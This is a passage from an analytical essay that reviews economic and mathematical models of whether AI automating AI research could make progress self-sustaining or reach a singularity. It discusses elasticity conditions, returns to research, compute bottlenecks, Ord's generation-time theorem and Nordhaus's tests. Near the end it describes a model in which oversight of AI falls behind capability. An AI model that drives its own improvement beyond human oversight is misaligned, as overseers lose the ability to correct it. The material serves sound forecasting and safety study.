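Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their uplift at about 12. This agreement is weak support, because reasonable weights give anything from about 5 to 49, and reports of this kind have been misleading before. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can indicate how large an uplift to look for but can't show that AI was the cause.

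If labour has a weight of only 0.3, the required uplift is about four times what even the staff claim, and AI's effect on labour probably explains only part of the doubling. Anthropic's statement in April suggested a low weight, since it said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was the 4 from its survey, the required uplift is about 40, which implies a weight of about 0.25. Redwood Research was very sceptical and put the required uplift at around 5. If Anthropic was right, METR's doubling is hard to explain by AI labour alone.

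An uplift of 10 would also mean that AI now helps with much more than coding. By Kwa's formula, code output would have to rise a hundredfold if AI sped up only coding, but a 33-fold rise would be enough if AI also made planning, analysis and the rest of the job three times as fast. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing its code output for the autumn and how its researchers now divide their time.

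## Testing whether the improvement loop sustains itself

Even if AI caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, the loop in which AI improves AI may be too weak to keep progress speeding up. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would improve a company's algorithms by 10% a year, and every 1% improvement makes its AI useful enough to add another 0.5%. The 10% then leads to a further 5%, which leads to 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. AI has doubled the pace, but the pace stays at 20% a year, and if the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow to a stop.

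If every 1% improvement instead led to a further improvement of 1% or more, the loop would sustain itself without new staff or chips. METR's finding, which Salvaggio sums up as two years of benchmark gains in one year, is compatible with either kind of loop.

### The condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a test that separates the two cases. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors work at universities.

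The test asks how much the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises. Efficiency affects its own improvement directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also does so through capability: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms further. Each step has an elasticity:

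- d is the direct response of yearly improvement to efficiency.
- c is the response of capability to efficiency.
- e is the response of research effort to capability.
- i is the response of yearly improvement to research effort.

Elasticities multiply along a path. If 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capability adds 0.5% to research effort, then 1% more efficiency adds 1% to effort. Separate paths add up, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

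d + c × e × i > 1

With d = 0.4, c = 2, e = 0.5 and i = 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Raising e to 0.7 brings the total to 1.1, which is enough.

The threshold is one because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If efficiency doubles and the yearly improvement also doubles, the growth rate stays the same. The table shows growth rates for three totals, starting from 10% a year.

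| Total elasticity | Efficiency 1 | Efficiency 2 | Efficiency 4 | Efficiency 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3.5% | Growth continues but slows |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 28% | Growth keeps speeding up |

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI research is unusual because AI can do some of it. But the elasticities can change, so a loop above one today may fall below it later. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

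### Putting numbers in

Nobody has good measurements of d and i separately. Subtracting d from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − d gets around this:

[i ÷ (1 − d)] × e × c > 1

The part in brackets is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so we can estimate it from past data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

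The estimate of c comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. The index's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the result, because if each point were half as large, there would be twice as many points, each corresponding to half as much extra research.

The paper has almost no direct evidence for the remaining parameter, e, so it calculates how large e would have to be for the loop to sustain itself: 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly double research effort. With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last one.

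They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9% per point over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. This gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the 1 it would need to sustain itself.

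The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold uplift to staff would raise total research effort by less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. The calculation also combines two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

But the current gain per point could be higher than the average. If the whole uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the current gain would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

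### How firm the verdict is

The 6.5 figure is the best-measured input because it comes from a line fitted across many models, but it relies on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. Staff growth is fairly well documented, although the figures count employees rather than researchers.

Growth in efficiency is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for the whole development process, and data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Growth in research effort is uncertain too, because companies don't publish what they spend on inference (running trained models) for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold.

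The table changes one assumption at a time. The fivefold growth in effort and the halved response of capability are illustrative. The other rows use figures given earlier or the endpoints of published ranges.

| Change to the calibration | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 0.21 |
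| Research effort grows 2-fold a year | 10% | 0.89 |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 23% | 0.38 |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much | 31% | 0.28 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort | 15% | 0.31 |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 15% | 1.13 |

Two of these changes reverse the conclusion, and both are plausible. Under the calibration, the loop was more likely than not below one up to mid-2026, but the calibration doesn't rule out that it has since risen above one.

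### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model from Cunningham and colleagues, but in their own calibration the loop falls short by less than a factor of two.

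The condition is the same, so the gap comes from the inputs. If the return to research and the response of capability stay at 1 and 6.5, Naam's range implies that each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, compared with the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported.

A method based on spending can produce figures this low. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. The gain from one ECI point is then the share spent on inference for research, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI copies that one point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that this increase is 15% to 30%. If inference takes a tenth of the research budget, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, which is 5 to 10 times too little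 to sustain the loop. For a point to add the required 15%, inference would have to take at least half the budget. The true share is unknown, but it is rising fast if OpenAI's 100-fold increase is typical.

Naam also argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI results, and that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain their pace. These claims fit a loop below one. His claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks weaker, because METR reported one at Anthropic six weeks later. Naam had allowed for this kind of error, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

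Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He expected coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

### Returns to software research

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become self-sustaining once AI does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers that case, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so c × e equals 1 and whether the loop sustains itself depends only on the return to research.

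Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

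The return to research is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is about 0.6 in the fizzling example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Estimates from real fields fall on both sides of one:

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
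| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The range for computer vision alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4, partly because these estimates leave out some improvements in capability. They lowered that range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and some of those gains may have depended on that growth.

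A return below one could still bring a period of very fast progress. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and the return were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

These estimates need better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds suggestive but highly uncertain signs that returns exceed one, and criticises the debate for relying on weak data and misspecified models. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

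### More tasks and cheaper work

Measuring research effort as a single number assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of compute). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above one on both, and the lower return determines the pace.

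Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. This gives a return of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do half the work now, their share falls to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, and still gets a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

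He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return did in another 37%, and only the efficiency return did in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

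Tadepalli's high estimate of the return on capability deserves more doubt than its range suggests. He assumes that AI automates tasks from shortest to longest, but a researcher's ten-minute decision about which result to trust may be harder to automate than a week of coding. He also leaves out the compute that experiments use.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which estimates the loop's strength so far. He examines where the loop leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at recent rates, and its strength could be below one now and rise above it later.

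### What could hold the loop back

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to be sceptical of explosive growth. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

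**Experiment compute.** A million AI researchers would achieve little if they had too few chips to run their experiments. Experiments already use most research compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could design experiments better, catch bugs beforehand and stop failing runs early. They could also learn more from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

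This reply is weaker if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With compute fixed at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. There is evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale. That may be because companies kept buying chips and looked for algorithms to suit them, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find different ones. No data show whether they would, which makes compute the most serious of the bottlenecks.

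More capable AI also brings in money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger version of their model and consider it obvious that it already happens at individual companies. The added revenue could speed up progress even if the software loop stayed below one, but the acceleration would then depend on a growing supply of chips.

**Training time.** Training a leading model can take months, however quickly AI researchers think. Forethought argues that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the company can cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Some improvements, such as better tools around a model, don't need a long training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.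 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives training time a larger role in determining whether growth could become infinite.

Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Filtering web text gives a one-time gain, but AI can help create new training tasks, especially where a program can check the answers. A shortage of data may therefore do more to limit which skills accelerate than to stop the acceleration. The loop needs only the skills that AI research uses, so AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work with little data and no clear test of success. Such an acceleration would sustain itself but fall short of Good's definition.

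**Human judgment.** Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One researcher at a leading company expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers.

An experiment by METR supports the sceptics. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who soon strip the low branches. One reply to the sceptics is that a more capable model can reach higher branches. Whether the loop sustains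 itself then depends on how much further improvement each new model can find, which one experiment cannot show.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work, in which case Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. If AI improves only one of two training processes that cost the same, it can't cut the total cost by more than half.

The return to research already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Someone who accepts a measured return of 1 and then judges the loop less likely to sustain itself because ideas are getting harder to find counts that difficulty twice. It is reasonable to argue that the return will fall. It must reach zero at the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

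In the interviews, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Others pointed out that people who expect such automation tend to join these companies, which have reason to impress investors. Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also predate most of the rise in AI's share of research, so they are better evidence of which obstacles researchers took seriously than of how strong the loop is now.

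### Davidson's revision

METR's report made Davidson, co-author of the Forethought analysis, much more confident that AI will soon automate all AI R&D, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

| Stage | Davidson's revised view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ECI scores add research labour | Much stronger than he thought | A moderate rise in scores brought a large rise in labour |
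| More labour adds total research effort | Stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck | Progress roughly doubled without compute holding it back |
| More effort raises ECI scores | Slightly stronger | Some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning |

His argument also applies to people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If progress doubled without much extra research labour, each unit of research effort must have produced more, so the last stage is stronger than expected. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one stage.

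The evidence for the first stage is less clear than Davidson suggests. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in March and, informally, at about 12 by the autumn. If Anthropic's internal index kept rising at its recent pace, its models gained about 16 points in those seven months. Uplift that triples over 16 points grows by about 7% per point, no higher than the earlier 9%. Informal reports are weak evidence, and a point on the internal index may not equal a point on the ECI, but these figures do not show the gain per point rising towards 15%.

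Davidson's view of the second stage assumes that labour accelerated while compute did not. If so, the doubling is evidence against some economists' expectation that slow growth in one input will hold back the whole process. But Tadepalli's separate analysis of Anthropic attributes much of the speed-up to growth in research compute. If he is right, the doubling is weak evidence of how much labour can achieve without more chips.

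Davidson concludes that the evidence "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if progress does not keep accelerating, and he doubts that society could handle that pace.

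## Working out whether growth could run to a mathematical singularity

If the improvement loop became strong enough to sustain itself, AI progress would keep speeding up. The loop was probably still too weak for that in mid-2026. But progress can keep speeding up without reaching a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which capability becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches one, a much stricter use than Good's.

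In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use an economic model to simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and get a singularity within six years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a mathematical singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because each round of AI improving AI takes time.

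### Powers of one and two

The usual starting point is an equation in which capability, A, grows in proportion to a power of itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, and k sets the overall pace. The power r is the total elasticity, so 1% more capability makes capability rise r% faster. Suppose k is 1, capability starts at 1 and time is in years.

With r = 1, the solution is A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. Once capability has doubled, it rises twice as fast but must rise twice as far to double again. Every doubling therefore takes the same time, about 0.69 years.

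With r = 2, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − t). Each time capability doubles, it grows four times as fast, but the next doubling requires an increase only twice as large, so it takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on. All of them fit into one year, and at t = 1 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that a power of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then solved the equation for powers barely above 1. With the same starting values, the blow-up comes after 10 years for a power of 1.1 and after 100 years for a power of 1.01. Lowering the power toward 1 delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it until the power reaches 1.

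### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A power law is only one way in which growth might depend on capability. Ord replaces it with any function f(A) that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting capability to infinity

If this integral converges, meaning that its value is finite, capability reaches infinity at t*. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral equals 1, which matches the one year in the example above. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach capability A is log A (the natural logarithm), which has no upper limit.

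If capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its growth is faster than exponential because the percentage growth rate rises with log A. But capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the time needed to reach a given level rises with log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but has no upper limit. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially, a pattern known as double-exponential growth.

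The table shows how many years four growth rules take to reach a given capability. Two of them use 1 + log A instead of log A, as Moravec did, so that growth can start from A = 1.

| Capability | A | A(1 + log A) | A(1 + log A)² | A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 2.07 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
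| About a million | 13.86 | 2.70 | 0.93 | 0.999999 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 1 | 1 |

Squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. Without the square, capability always stays finite, though it passes 10^300 after about six and a half years.

Kurzweil preferred the A log A form, and Ord gives a reason it might hold that is similar to Kurzweil's own. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil also found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", as Ord quotes him. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth rates "will still be finite", though extreme enough to seem like a rupture in history. In the book's epilogue, he speculated that there might be one exception,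 because a civilisation that could create and colonise other universes might exceed any finite level of intelligence.

Ord thinks the most likely kind of explosive growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, because AI progress comes in steps. Only a narrow range of functions grows this way. If progress were continuous, he would treat this kind of growth as a minor case, since a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could rule it out.

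### Generation time and Ord's theorem

A company has to finish a better model or tool before using it to build the next one. The generation time is the time one turn of this loop takes. Each turn brings a finite improvement, so a finite number of turns cannot add up to infinity. Growth could reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many turns fit before that date, which requires the turns to keep getting shorter.

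Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any finite amount. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail this condition. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, though slowly: a thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds two years. The first schedule cannot produce a singularity however large the improvements grow, while the second produces one even if each generation adds only a single point of capability.

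The doubling time, which people quote much more often, cannot replace the generation time. Suppose every turn takes six months, and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, and keeps shrinking towards zero. But ten years contain only twenty turns, so capability is still finite when they end. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that capability will become infinite in a finite time.

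Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same result with a continuous model in which better AI helps research only after a delay. They use estimates from Chan and colleagues as an illustration, not a forecast. Capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months if there is no delay, but any fixed delay keeps it finite at all times. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so capability at 100 times its starting level grows to 10,000 times and then 100 million times that starting level. The proof does not cover a loop in which better AI also helps research instantly, but this gap is small because even a program that rewrites its own instructions takes time to run.

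### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The best-known model with a shrinking generation time is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. In the version Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, the first doubling takes two years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, but every two years once AI researchers match the whole human computer science community. People buy more AI researchers each year, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys even more of them. If a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the human community at the starting price, his equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with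 a hundredth they take 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

In an earlier model, from *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

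Moravec thought this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Growth was only exponential if speed rose in proportion to knowledge, but it still reached a singularity if speed rose with the square of knowledge.

The same contrast appears with discrete turns. If the nth generation of computers is n times as fast as the first, a first turn of 24 months is followed by turns of 12, 8 and 6 months, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the turns take 24, 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many of them take only about 3.3 years in total. The model can therefore reach a singularity even if computer speed rises less than exponentially from one generation to the next.

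### A floor of one month

Solomonoff's speed explosion depends on doublings becoming implausibly short. The thirtieth would have to take about a tenth of a second, including the time to design and manufacture new chips. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Month it ends, with no floor | Month it ends, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 | 24 |
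| 2nd | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3rd | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4th | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5th | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7th | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 18th | 262,144 | Just before 48 | 59.5 |

The floor has no effect until the sixth doubling. From then on, speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. Speed stays finite in month 48 and at every later date. Even so, after five years it is about 260,000 times its starting level, whereas one doubling every two years would have raised it less than sixfold.

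Speed keeps doubling every month only if each turn continues to double it. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

### What keeps the loop from turning faster

The loops that could improve AI have very different generation times. In Ord's examples, redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model) takes seconds, developing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technology that prints the most advanced chips) takes decades. The fastest loops soon run out of improvements because they change only a small part of the system, as when an agent keeps rewriting its scaffold but not the model inside it.

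Training runs and experiments limit how fast the loops that change the model itself can run. Eth and Davidson see possible workarounds for both, and Ord accepts that AI could shorten any of these loops by a substantial factor. But a mathematical singularity requires infinitely many turns of a loop in a finite time, so the time per turn must eventually fall below any limit. A workaround that cuts training from two months to two days would still leave each turn taking at least two days.

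More research effort cannot fully make up for a slow feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. If each small gain leads to a gain twice as large one cycle later, and a cycle takes six months, extra effort cannot make these gains double more often than every six months, but shortening the cycle can.

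Ord therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through phases. Progress would start at a human-driven exponential pace, then speed up as AI shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off near a ceiling on capability. Physics might set that ceiling, but a shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks could set a much lower one.

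### No infinity does not mean no upheaval

Almost certainly, nothing physical can become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. But an intelligence explosion could still be worth worrying about, because any harm would come at some finite level of capability and some finite speed.

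Solomonoff thought the infinity in his equations was unrealistic, but he expected at least 100-fold growth in the 11 years before it. He compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, such as relativity, cars, lasers and digital computers, in a single year. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged, could be dangerously fast.

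A hard ceiling on capability does not guarantee a slow transition. Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to a fixed ceiling and superintelligence at 80% of it. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback from AI to research, but less than half a year with the strongest feedback he considers. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the result shows only that a very abrupt transition is compatible with a ceiling.

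Oversight can fall behind capability even when growth is only exponential. In an example from Li and colleagues, AI researchers gradually move from improving capability to improving oversight, just fast enough that capability grows exponentially instead of reaching a singularity. Capability and oversight both start at 1. When capability reaches 100, 90% of the researchers work on oversight, which has reached only about 13. When capability reaches 10,000, 99% of them work on oversight, which has reached 140. Oversight lags because the example assumes that progress gets harder more quickly in oversight than in capability. Nobody has measured whether it does, and the ratio between the two numbers is at best a rough guide to safety.

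A measure of AI can also become infinite without any upheaval. Suppose a model makes one mistake every 100 hours, then one every 1,000 hours, then none. Its average time between failures has become infinite, but only because it now does one kind of task perfectly. According to Ord, METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

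If growth can't be infinite, AI progress could still stop anywhere from just above today's level to far beyond human ability. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what physics allows, which leaves room for a very large rise in ability but doesn't show that current methods can achieve one.

### Using the models over a limited range

A model that predicts a singularity can be accurate for most of a process even if it eventually fails. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% more capable than the last and takes 10% less time to develop, starting at three months. Infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months, so the model puts a singularity there. If no generation can take less than a week, the model is still accurate for the first 28 months, during which capability rises about 25,000-fold. An exponential forecast based on the first generation would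 be much less accurate, predicting a rise of only about 43-fold over the same period.

The date of the singularity is the least reliable part of such a model. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was still finite a month before that date, as Li and colleagues noted. Yet hyperbolic growth describes much of the past well. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The six-year figure from Davidson and colleagues is likewise unreliable as a date for a singularity, but it suggests how soon very fast growth might come under their assumptions, and by when something their model leaves out must have begun to limit growth.

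Measurements so far cannot show whether capability would reach infinity in a finite time, because that depends on how fast it grows at every later level. If an index grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the index would still be finite at every future date.

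Chance adds further uncertainty even when a model is correct. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random times, but more often on average as capability rises. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, there is a 90% chance that the blow-up comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each one doubles capability, that range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months. In the doubling case, an observer must see nine improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. By then, less than two months remain on average before the blow-up. This assumes that the observer already knows the normal pace and how strongly any acceleration would raise it.

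Generation time is easier to observe than a distant singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If successive reports showed generation time getting shorter, the models of explosive growth would become more relevant. If it stopped falling while each generation brought roughly the same proportional gain, growth would become exponential, and the reported figures would show how fast it was.

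## Looking for effects in science and the economy

Several definitions of the singularity require change outside AI companies. The economists' definition requires a sharp and lasting rise in growth, and von Neumann's requires the end of familiar ways of living. Outside effects also help check whether Good's definition has been met, because a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work should eventually produce discoveries and products that outsiders can count.

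Economists often call growth explosive when output rises by 30% a year, about ten times the world's recent rate. An economy approaching explosive growth should show signs well beforehand, and the economist William Nordhaus worked out what those signs would be.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) models an economy in which growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. As Robin Hanson explains in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (such as computers and software) is 1.25. When this elasticity is above one, firms replace labour with capital so readily that capital's share of total income rises as capital gets cheaper.

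A simplified version shows why growth accelerates. Let s be capital's share of income and g the growth rate of output. If the amount of capital grows as fast as output, then g = s × (10% + g), which rearranges to:

g = 10% × s ÷ (1 − s)

A rise in capital's share is an early warning of explosive growth. Growth is about 4% when the share is 30%, 10% when it is 50%, and 30% when it is 75%. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share grows by 2% a year and takes 46 years to rise from 30% to 75%. After 60 years it reaches 100%, and the formula gives infinite growth.

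Nordhaus derived six such indicators and compared them with economic data.

| Indicator | Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
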